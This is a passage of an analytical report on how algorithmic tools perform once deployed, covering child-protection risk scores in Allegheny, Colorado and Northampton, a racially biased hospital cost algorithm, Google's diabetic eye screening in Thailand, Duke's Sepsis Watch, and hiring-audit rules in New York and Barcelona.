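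In their simplest comparison, the gap narrowed because the investigation rate fell by about 4 points for reports involving Black children and hardly changed for those involving only white children. In Cheng and colleagues' figures, both rates rose. The two studies cover different years, and one counts reports while the other counts children. It is fairly clear that the gap narrowed, but less clear whether Black families faced fewer investigations as a result.

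Another reason for caution is that the researchers had no comparison group of similar reports that the tool didn't affect, so they had to assume that the gap would otherwise have continued on its earlier trend. Their yearly figures also show the gap narrowing sharply when the tool was introduced and then widening again, although the improvement lasted among high-risk reports.

The analysis of removals did have a comparison group, the abuse reports that the county must always investigate. Relative to those reports, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half. That estimate is uncertain and passes only a loose test of statistical significance.

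Two of the paper's three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county and still work with it on other projects. They also have interests in a data consulting company. They disclose these ties, which do not make their results wrong but are a good reason to want evidence from other teams and from studies with stronger designs. Cheng and colleagues also relied on the county for data and access, but did their analysis independently.

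### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Small teams of social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and agree on a response. They could look up a risk score for a random half of households, but they did not have to use it, and no score triggered a default response. The teams wrote the score down in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

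Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers had not used. The comparison group had 16.6 injury admissions per 100 children. Access to the score reduced admissions by 3.4 per 100 children, or 21 per cent. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7 times in 100. The abstract dated January 2025 still gives an earlier estimate of 29 per cent, but the table of results and the conclusion give 21 per cent.

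An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a change that chance would produce a little less than 5 times in 100. The researchers chose the six measures in advance but not the way of combining them, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks. The trial was too small to show whether removals from home changed.

Teams with the score also investigated Black children less often. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. Teams with it investigated both groups at about the same rate. But only 170 Black children were in the trial, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children. The direction of the change is credible because it appeared under several ways of recording race, but there is little reason to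 expect a 60-point improvement elsewhere.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the same number of children had been selected for investigation by the tool's score alone. This would have led to investigations of many more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers' decisions did. As in Allegheny, disparities were smallest when workers used the tool, compared with workers alone or the tool alone, although some of these estimates are imprecise.

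### Why the score may have helped

Workers did not investigate more of the children with high scores, which would have been the obvious explanation. The chance of an investigation hardly varied with the score in either group, and the total number of investigations stayed the same.

But the teams investigated different children. Among children whose reports the teams dismissed, those in the group with scores later suffered less harm. Among the children they investigated, the share found with an injury rose from 6 to about 11 per cent. Both results suggest that teams got better at recognising which children were in danger.

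Grimon and Mills think this happened because the score summarised the family's past. Teams had only minutes to decide, and without a score they had to piece together the history from old records. With a score, they could concentrate on the new allegation, which the tool did not use. Hypothetically, a team that sees a score of 17 might ask whether the caller has reported anything new or only repeated a complaint that investigators have already checked, and a team that sees a 4 could still investigate a report of a toddler with a fresh burn.

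The teams' notes give this explanation some support. Teams with access to the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words that separate past from present, such as "new" and "prior". The benefits came mostly in complicated cases, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

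But word counts are a crude measure of attention. Grimon and Mills also acknowledge that seeing any number on the screen, high or low, might have reminded teams to think about family history. A trial that showed some teams a written summary instead of a score could help settle this.

The explanation may not apply to Allegheny, where the largest changes came at scores that triggered the default. Grimon and Mills doubt that a default would have added much in Colorado, because teams that could see the scores had already found most of the high-scoring children who needed help. The children with a score of 20 whom these teams chose not to investigate went on to have only slightly more hospital-recorded harm than the average child in the comparison group.

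### Other tests in working offices

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on a second trial, in Northampton County, which covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a risk score alongside the usual records. Children at the highest predicted risk got more services and more foster-care placements, while little changed for others. The study also found fewer later reports of maltreatment and no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

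In the Northampton trial, the score led to more intervention for high-scoring children, while in the Colorado trial it helped teams choose among children at every level of risk. A county that buys a similar tool cannot assume that its staff will respond in either of these ways.

Child-protection staff may hardly respond to risk scores. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where a technical limitation let teams see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and to choose a less intrusive kind of investigation more often. The effects were small, did not extend to higher-risk reports and faded with time, as the effect of Kentucky's bail law did. The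 finding is more believable because Vaithianathan helped build the Allegheny tool and so had little reason to want the effects to be small.

The trials answer fairly well the narrow question of whether a particular group of staff does better with a score than without one. Staff in Colorado probably did. In Northampton, staff intervened more where predicted risk was highest, and later reports fell. The trials cannot show whether these gains would last for years, and neither compared the tool with other uses of the money, such as hiring more screeners. The Colorado trial had no default, so it did not directly test Allegheny's. It also had no group in which the tool decided alone, because state law requires investigations of some allegations however low the score.

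### Removal as a stand-in for harm

Critics' most basic objection is that the tools predict whether officials will remove a child from home, which is an imperfect measure of whether the child is in danger. Officials don't remove children whose abuse goes unnoticed, and courts sometimes remove children who would have been safe at home. Any bias against Black or poor families in those decisions carries over into the scores, as with a model trained on arrests. Hospital software that uses cost as a proxy for health need has a similar weakness.

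The tools' defenders can point to hospital records, which the developers did not use for training. *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk* (2020), a news release from Auckland University of Technology, reports that children whom the Allegheny tool identified as at risk were considerably more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries, abuse or self-harm. Vaithianathan was again one of the researchers. In the Colorado trial, children with higher scores also had more harm recorded in hospital data, and the pattern was similar across the main racial, ethnic and income groups.

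This is good evidence that the scores detect real danger on average, but it does not show that a given score means the same danger for every group. Hospital records can also be biased. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black and more likely to miss it if the child was white. Injury admissions are probably less vulnerable to this bias than abuse diagnoses, which is one reason to give the Colorado injury result more weight than evaluations based on child-protection records.

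Some of those evaluations depend on the same proxy as the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a report as wrongly dismissed by the county if a child was removed within six months. By that measure, mistakes fell by 22 per cent for white children and 11 per cent for Black children. The researchers assume that courts remove only children who have been maltreated, which they acknowledge is not always true.

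The same question applies to the additional foster-care placements in Northampton, which were a success only if those children needed to leave home. The fall in later reports suggests that at least some did. But new reports about the household that prompted the first one might fall even if the placement was unnecessary, because the child no longer lives there.

### Whose records the tool can see

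Allegheny County has far more data about families who use public services than about families who don't. One screener told Cheng and colleagues that a family on welfare would score higher than a comparable family with private insurance, "Because those people go to private therapists." The county replies that for 45 per cent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families got without them. It also removed public assistance from the model's inputs in 2018.

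Neither point fully answers the screener. A family can have records in other public systems, such as mental health services or the courts, while a richer family with the same problems has none. The richer family's score is then low because information is missing, and a child in danger there is easier to overlook. Dropping one input does not supply the missing records. Screeners can make up for some of the missing information, as those Cheng and colleagues interviewed tried to do, but only if they know which records the tool lacks.

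The objection about disability is closely related. The first Allegheny model used public behavioural health records among its inputs, so a parent who sought treatment for a mental illness, or got it for a child, could have a higher score. That would penalise people for getting help that might make the home safer. The Colorado developers left disability out of their model, but earlier contact with social services could still act as a proxy for it. Rittenhouse and colleagues report results by race, and Grimon and Mills by race, ethnicity, sex and income. Neither team compares families with and without a disabled member, so their favourable findings do not answer this objection.

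### What families can say about it

Families have little opportunity to object. In the Colorado county, families often never learn that someone reported them if the teams dismiss the report. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes seven discussion groups about such tools with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and non-profit administrators. Most responses were negative. Participants feared wider surveillance and more racism, thought the money would do more good if given to families, and wanted affected families to have more say in how agencies use the tools.

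The department replies that many of the concerns seem unjustified and that nobody had shown the participants the evidence of smaller racial gaps. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that the tool makes disparities worse, but it doesn't address the request for a say or the view that the money should go to families, which a parent could still hold after reading every trial. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised the same kind of objection before anyone had tested Smart Check.

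Allegheny's own screeners also knew little about how the tool worked. According to interviews that the department cites, they did not know which data it used or how much each item counted, and some reran it with slightly different information to find out. Some felt pressure to follow the score and thought managers discounted their feedback. The county relies on these workers to notice wrong scores, so it has a practical reason to explain the tool to them and act on what they report.

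## Hospital software tested on data and then used by staff

Hospital software can also predict a stand-in for the outcome that matters, as child-protection tools do when they predict removals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied commercial software that American hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This care is expensive, so health systems want to give it to the patients who will benefit most, and they assume that those are the sickest. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

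### A fair prediction of the wrong thing

The software uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to produce a risk score. It does not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For other patients above the 55th, the hospital asked their own doctors to consider enrolling them.

Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial tool this closely. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores, the label and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. One of their tests was calibration, which requires that the same score mean the same average outcome in every group. This is close to the sufficiency standard in Northpointe's defence of COMPAS. The software's label was the cost of a patient's care in the following year, and it was well calibrated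 for cost. But when the researchers compared how ill patients with the same score were, they found a large gap between Black and white patients.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

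Both results can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Suppose two patients have the same four illnesses, and one costs $10,000 a year while the other costs $8,200 because she can't get time off work to see a specialist. Even a model that predicts cost perfectly will rank the first patient higher, so making the model more accurate would not help the second.

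Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that it may stem from transport, jobs, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they were assigned a Black doctor.

Cost was a reasonable label for the manufacturer because the programme was partly meant to save money and insurers already record what they pay. The Society of Actuaries had also compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, so a company that wanted to do well in that comparison had little reason to check its scores against how ill patients were.

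### Changing the label

The researchers trained three new models, changing only the label. They then looked at the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
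| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The patients in that group also accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which an insurer might reasonably object to.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, without adding race to the model or changing how it learned. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

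This is the best evidence so far that a technical repair can work. Obermeyer and colleagues knew what was wrong with their labels because they understood why a patient's illness does or doesn't lead to a medical bill, whereas Amsterdam's team reweighted its cases without knowing whether its labels were right.

However, the 84 per cent comes from rerunning the model on existing records. The manufacturer and the researchers hoped to include improvements in a later version, but the paper has no results from patients actually selected by the repaired model. The new label also counts a condition only after somebody diagnoses it, and Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits despite being sicker. If some of their illnesses were still undiagnosed, the repaired model would underestimate their needs too.

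Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that closing the gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They calculated this by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, using illnesses recorded in the year the software was meant to predict. That information isn't available when a model makes its prediction, so the 26.7 per cent in the table is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

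Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 per cent. Allegheny's call screeners changed the racial balance of their tool's recommendations much more, but a hospital can't assume that its staff will do the same.

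### Google's eye-screening model in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60 per cent of people with diabetes each year, but according to the technology news site Fudzilla the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, made a first assessment and sent the images to an ophthalmologist, whose reply could take weeks. Most nurses felt able to tell whether the disease was present, but their skill varied.

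Google had a model that seemed well suited to this problem. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* tested it on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The model caught 97 per cent of the cases that needed a referral, while human graders caught 74 per cent. But the test included only images clear enough to grade.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched the model in use at eleven Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses. Pupils widen in the dark, which lets more light reach the retina, but many clinics had no room that nurses could darken properly, so photos came out dim or blurred. The model did not grade such images, sometimes even when the nurse thought she could read them herself. In the first six months it rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 images.

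The share of patients affected may have been higher. If a clinic takes one photo of each eye and the rejections are unrelated, 38 per cent of patients will have at least one photo rejected. But both photos come from the same room on the same day, so rejections probably cluster, and the true figure was likely between 21 and 38 per cent.

Under the study's rules, a patient whose photo the model could not grade had to see a specialist, often at a distant hospital. The patient could lose a day's pay to find out that nothing was wrong. Nurses retook photos to avoid these referrals, while other patients waited. The clinics also had to upload each image to a remote server. When the internet failed for two hours at one clinic, staff screened 100 people that day instead of the usual 200.

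The nurses also had to explain the study to patients and ask for their consent. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they feared an unnecessary referral would cause hardship. This was a sensible response to the rules, but it affected who joined the study.

Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes the research as a way to learn how an algorithm might help or "inadvertently hinder" diagnosis. After the fieldwork, Google changed the rules so that specialists reviewed ungradable photos alongside the patient's medical records before anyone had to travel. The model stayed the same, but a rejected photo was now much less of a burden on the patient.

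*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested the model on photos taken during patients' visits as part of the national programme. The model detected 91.4 per cent of cases that threatened a patient's sight, compared with 84.8 per cent for retina specialists who checked the same images, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The study ran from December 2018 to March 2020, overlapping with Beede and colleagues' visits, so the model was accurate during much of the time when nurses were struggling with it. Nearly a third of patients still got a referral, including those whose photos the model could not grade.

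Other countries have planned a role for human graders. In England, an evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes found that software could replace the first human grader at reasonable cost if people assessed every positive result and a random tenth of the negative ones, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026). Singapore uses a partly automated system nationally. Checking a random tenth of the negative results lets staff look for missed cases, which Amsterdam's welfare office could not do when it checked only the people it suspected.

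### Sepsis Watch and the phone calls

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure. Early treatment helps, but doctors often disagree about which patients have sepsis. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had already tried automatic warnings. For some high-risk patients, a warning popped up more than 100 times a day, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of the warnings, according to Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. They helped build the replacement, Sepsis Watch, which went live in the emergency department in November 2018.

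Sepsis Watch estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour. The hospital gave the app to its rapid response nurses, who look after deteriorating patients throughout the building, to spare the emergency doctors another stream of alerts. The app shows a patient in red if the estimated risk is above 60 per cent and in black if the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis. The nurse phones the senior emergency doctor about every patient shown in either colour, and the doctor decides on treatment.

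At that threshold, only 20 per cent of high-risk alerts are correct. In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020), Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues report that on an average day there were about seven high-risk patients and fourteen who already met the criteria for sepsis. One or two of the seven would go on to develop it. A nurse therefore had to interrupt a busy senior doctor, often someone she had never met, about a patient who would probably not develop sepsis.

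The nurses worked out for themselves how to make these calls. They began reading the patient's chart before phoning, which the designers had not asked them to do. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. One nurse would mention the patient's cough and the tests the doctor had already ordered, to show that "this is not like, a cold call". Nurses also learned the doctors' schedules and asked the doctors how they were doing to judge their mood, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*.

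In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins call this repair work, meaning the effort people put into mending the relationships and routines that a new technology disrupts. At Duke, the app had reversed the usual chain of command by having nurses prompt senior doctors about a diagnosis. The repair did not restore the old arrangement. In *Sepsis Watch in Practice* (2020), McNealy quotes an essay on the project that describes such work as "creating a new set of practices and possibilities".

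Repair work can conflict with a tool's purpose. Hao (2023) reports in the MIT Technology Review article *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* that nurses decided to make one call a day covering several patients, at a time when doctors were least busy. If they had always done so, many warnings would have arrived too late, since the model looks only four hours ahead. Practice seems to have varied, however. In interviews by Sandhu and colleagues, nurses described calls about individual patients, and doctors complained of calls at random times. Some nurses also waited for more test results before phoning, which made the call easier to defend but left doctors less time to act.

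### Why the design left this work out

The workflow required nurses to phone the doctor, but it treated the call as only passing on information and included no guidance on persuading a sceptical doctor they didn't know. Early on, some doctors asked whether the calls were related to a lawsuit, because they worried about being sued if they declined to treat someone who later developed sepsis. The designers could hardly have scripted a response to that concern before the calls began.

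Elish and Watkins's second reason is that people in AI value inventing a system more than fitting it into a workplace. They describe the work of invention as typically "elite and masculine", while the work of fitting a system in goes unseen. This is plausible for the field, but Duke's team is a poor example of such neglect. Two of the nurses helped design the system, and the hospital created a full-time post to support its introduction and invited researchers to study the effects. Getting Sepsis Watch into use took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person, not counting the time of students and trainees.

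Some of the nurses' improvisations later became part of the system. Nurses had been keeping notes on a paper form, so an update in January 2019 let them write longer comments in the app and see which treatments a doctor had ordered. The hospital also had them call the patient's bedside nurse about unfinished treatment, instead of the nurse managing arrivals.

The doctors were less enthusiastic than the nurses. One said every call was "completely disruptive to workflow". Another said that whenever he ordered blood cultures, a test for infection, he would get a Sepsis Watch call an hour later. Sendak and colleagues confirm that the model's inputs include tests and treatments that doctors order when they suspect sepsis, because these made its predictions more accurate. Some alerts may therefore have told doctors what they already suspected, and although a nurse's tact can make such calls more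 welcome, it doesn't make them more useful.

### Did patients do better?

The evidence on Sepsis Watch is weaker than its reputation suggests. Hao reports that it dramatically reduced deaths but describes the evidence as anecdotal. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report* says that the hospital doubled its compliance with a set of sepsis treatments due within three hours. But in the months before launch, 51 per cent of emergency patients with sepsis were already getting antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within that time, and doubling that figure would take it above 100 per cent. The institute must mean a different measure, presumably the official one that hospitals report to the government from a sample of charts.

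A 2025 review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, presents compliance figures from before the launch as evidence of improvement.

Duke registered a trial of Sepsis Watch that included deaths among its outcomes. BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists 32,003 participants and a completion date of July 2019, but the results do not appear to have been published. The trial compared patients before and after the launch, so it could not fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of extra nursing attention. One doctor told Sandhu and colleagues that the programme had made everyone more vigilant, and that he imagined the Sepsis Watch team upstairs looking down on him. A hospital could separate the two effects by having nurses phone about patients chosen by the model in some weeks and by an ordinary checklist in others.

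Researchers have since tested the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, another health system. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026) describes its performance across sites as strong and such results as uncommon. This counts against a simple reading of the portability trap, since a model built for one hospital did transfer. But these tests measured only how well the model predicts, and another hospital would still need people willing to make the calls.

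Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, sells a competing model that hundreds of American hospitals use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) followed 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at ranking patients by risk. Staff had to deal with a great many alerts, few of which were right. The study recommends that each hospital test the model locally and plan how staff will handle false alarms.

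*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) studied another system in two emergency departments and provides the most encouraging evidence on survival. After the system was introduced, compliance with recommended treatment rose by 5 percentage points and deaths from sepsis in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points. This was also a before-and-after study, so other changes may have contributed to these results. Nurses reported alerting a doctor in about 55 per cent of cases, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. The nurses' role therefore seems to matter outside Duke too, although they may have alerted doctors about the patients who looked sickest, whom doctors would have treated quickly anyway.

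A randomised trial of a different kind of tool, which gave doctors feedback on their sepsis care, had more mixed results. Clinical Trials Arena reports that 82.9 per cent of doctors with the feedback met the treatment standard, compared with 70.1 per cent without it, but that deaths did not change significantly. The trial had only 301 patients, too few to settle whether the feedback reduces deaths. In a group of 150, a fall of 1.9 percentage points in the death rate would mean about three fewer deaths. Better compliance is worthwhile, but it does not prove that more patients survive.

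### What a longer test could have caught

Developers could have found the cost algorithm's fault by comparing its scores with a second outcome, using records hospitals already held. More years of data would not have revealed the fault, because they would have confirmed that the algorithm predicted cost equally well for both groups. Finding it required knowing that equally sick people can run up different bills, but not watching doctors at work.

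In Thailand, Google could have predicted the rejections and the queues before launch by running the model on every photo the clinics took, including the unclear ones, and by timing uploads from each site. These ordinary technical tests of the whole process would not have predicted that nurses would steer patients away from the study. The records would have shown low enrolment at some clinics, which might have looked like a lack of interest among patients.

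Duke ran a longer technical test in the three months before the launch. Sepsis Watch scored real patients without alerting the nurses, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases. To measure how often the model would have given staff new information, the team could have counted how many alerts would have come after a doctor had already ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But the researchers would have learned nothing about the nurses' calls from another year of silent testing, because nurses made no calls during it. They learned about the calls by spending time on the wards and interviewing the staff, who could explain why a nurse opened the chart before calling.

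## Hiring audits in New York and Barcelona

New York City's Local Law 144 only requires auditors of hiring software to calculate how often a tool favours applicants of each sex and race. They do not have to watch the tool in use, as researchers did at Duke. In Barcelona, an auditor tried to follow candidates through a public employment agency's whole hiring process.

### What New York's law covers

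*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes Local Law 144 as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must get an independent audit every year, post the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Candidates may ask for a different assessment, but the employer has to offer one only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

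The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules define this phrase narrowly to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. If two firms lease the same software for scoring CVs, a firm that gives the score half the weight and splits the rest between a written test and an interview needs an audit, but a firm that gives all three equal weight does not. Each firm decides for itself whether its use of the tool meets the definition, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision.

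Auditors must report the disparate impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, comparing each with the group selected most often. For a tool that gives scores, they count the people who score above the median of the whole sample, which may be far from the cutoff an employer uses. In an invented sample of 100 men and 100 women, 50 of each might score above the median, giving a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 14 men and 6 women, the women's ratio at that cutoff is 0.43.

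The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.50 complies by publishing that figure, but could still face a discrimination claim. Audits need not cover age, disability or pregnancy. They may also leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, which often means Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. Illinois has a more direct rule. According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026.

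### Why a missing audit proves little

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The students found no posted audit for 95 per cent of these employers, but the study cannot show that any of them broke the law. An employer with no posted audit may not use such a tool, may give its output too little weight for the law to apply, or may have put the report where the students didn't find it. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or keeping a finished audit private. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

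Employers have a reason to keep bad results private. A published ratio below 0.80 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs more than the fine for not publishing, which at $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted reports were below 0.80. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.80, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

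In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later analysed 116 audits and found that 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.80. This is consistent with the earlier count, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and only one has to be low for it to be included in the 53 per cent. It also shows that some employers publish unflattering results. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall.

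Many of these audits reveal little about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a firm can post an audit that includes almost none of its own applicants. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and some produced applicants' scores with a random number generator.

Missing information is more common. In 83 per cent of the audits, auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 40 of 100 women and half of the men advance, and another 50 applicants do not state their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27 per cent, and their ratio would be 0.53 instead of 0.80. If all 50 were women who advanced, the ratio would be 1.20. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of ratios could be below 0.80 under a worst-case assumption like the first,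 which they consider unlikely. Under a milder assumption, the figure was 28 per cent.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department. The department had found one breach in the audits posted by 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential breaches.

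The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to handle complaints better and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. The interviews could matter most, because whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight recruiters give its score, and nobody can learn that from a website.

The department also has more money and staff, and its commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that the city is also working on a broader strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers. But extra inspectors will achieve little if an employer can avoid an audit by giving the score slightly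 less weight.

### Seven stages in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with vacancies. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, divides the process into seven stages:

1. An employer sends in a vacancy, with its requirements, hours and pay.
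2. The agency assigns the vacancy to one analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and search words, and nobody records them.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, whose filters include sex and age.
5. TalentClue returns matching profiles, and the agency cannot see whom it left out.
6. The analyst reads the profiles and picks a shortlist, without recording reasons.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides. The agency does not systematically collect the results.

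Galdón-Clavell analysed about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, which gives a disparate impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant, but the shortlists were less even.

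| Entries | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Pay of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Pay above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

The agency also matched women with lower-paid vacancies. The average minimum salary was €16,492 for women and €17,639 for men, and the women's average was lower in 15 of 20 sectors.

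An overall ratio can hide gaps like these, as in an invented agency with 1,000 women and 1,000 men.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low salary | 84 of 600 (14%) | 56 of 400 (14%) | 1.00 |
| Middle salary | 28 of 400 (7%) | 54 of 600 (9%) | 0.78 |
| All | 112 of 1,000 (11.2%) | 110 of 1,000 (11.0%) | 1.02 |

Women do slightly better overall, although they do much worse for middle-salary vacancies. More of them are matched with low-salary vacancies, where everyone has a better chance of reaching the shortlist, and this raises their average.

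In Barcelona, there were gaps in shortlisting but parity among hires, so the mix of vacancies may not be the whole explanation. Employers may have chosen more women from the shortlists they received. The hiring records may also be too patchy to reveal a gap. A difference of 1.7 points would be statistically significant with more than about 3,300 hires, so the data probably contain fewer.

### Would a New York audit have found the gap?

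Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the kind New York requires would have found nothing wrong in Barcelona, because hiring was even overall. But New York's auditors measure whom a tool selects, and the closest equivalent in Barcelona is the shortlist. In 2017, roughly 18 per cent of candidates were shortlisted, and the rates for men and women differed by about 6.5 percentage points, so women's rate was probably around 0.7 times men's. By 2022, about 9 per cent were shortlisted and the gap was 1.3 points, which put the ratio at nearly 0.9. Annual audits of the shortlists would have shown the early gap and the later improvement, but not the differences by pay and age.

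A bigger weakness is that New York's law might not cover such an agency. An analyst reads the profiles and picks the shortlist, so the agency could plausibly argue that TalentClue's output never outweighs the analyst's judgement. The law would then reproduce the framing trap by exempting a process because people play a large part in it.

Galdón-Clavell also cites Wright and colleagues as finding that only 5 per cent of "covered employers" posted audits. But that figure is a share of all the employers in the study's sample, and nobody knows how many of those the law covered.

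### What the Barcelona records can support

The records are good evidence that women reached shortlists less often than men, since the gap appears in several breakdowns and in each year's figures. But they do not show why, because they contain nothing about candidates' qualifications, skills or experience. Men and women in the same pay band may have differed in ways an employer could legitimately consider. Galdón-Clavell says that candidates' preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts match candidates to vacancies. But candidates may state preferences in their profiles, and she suggests elsewhere that a rise in applications reduced everyone's chances, which implies that some candidates chose which vacancies to apply for.

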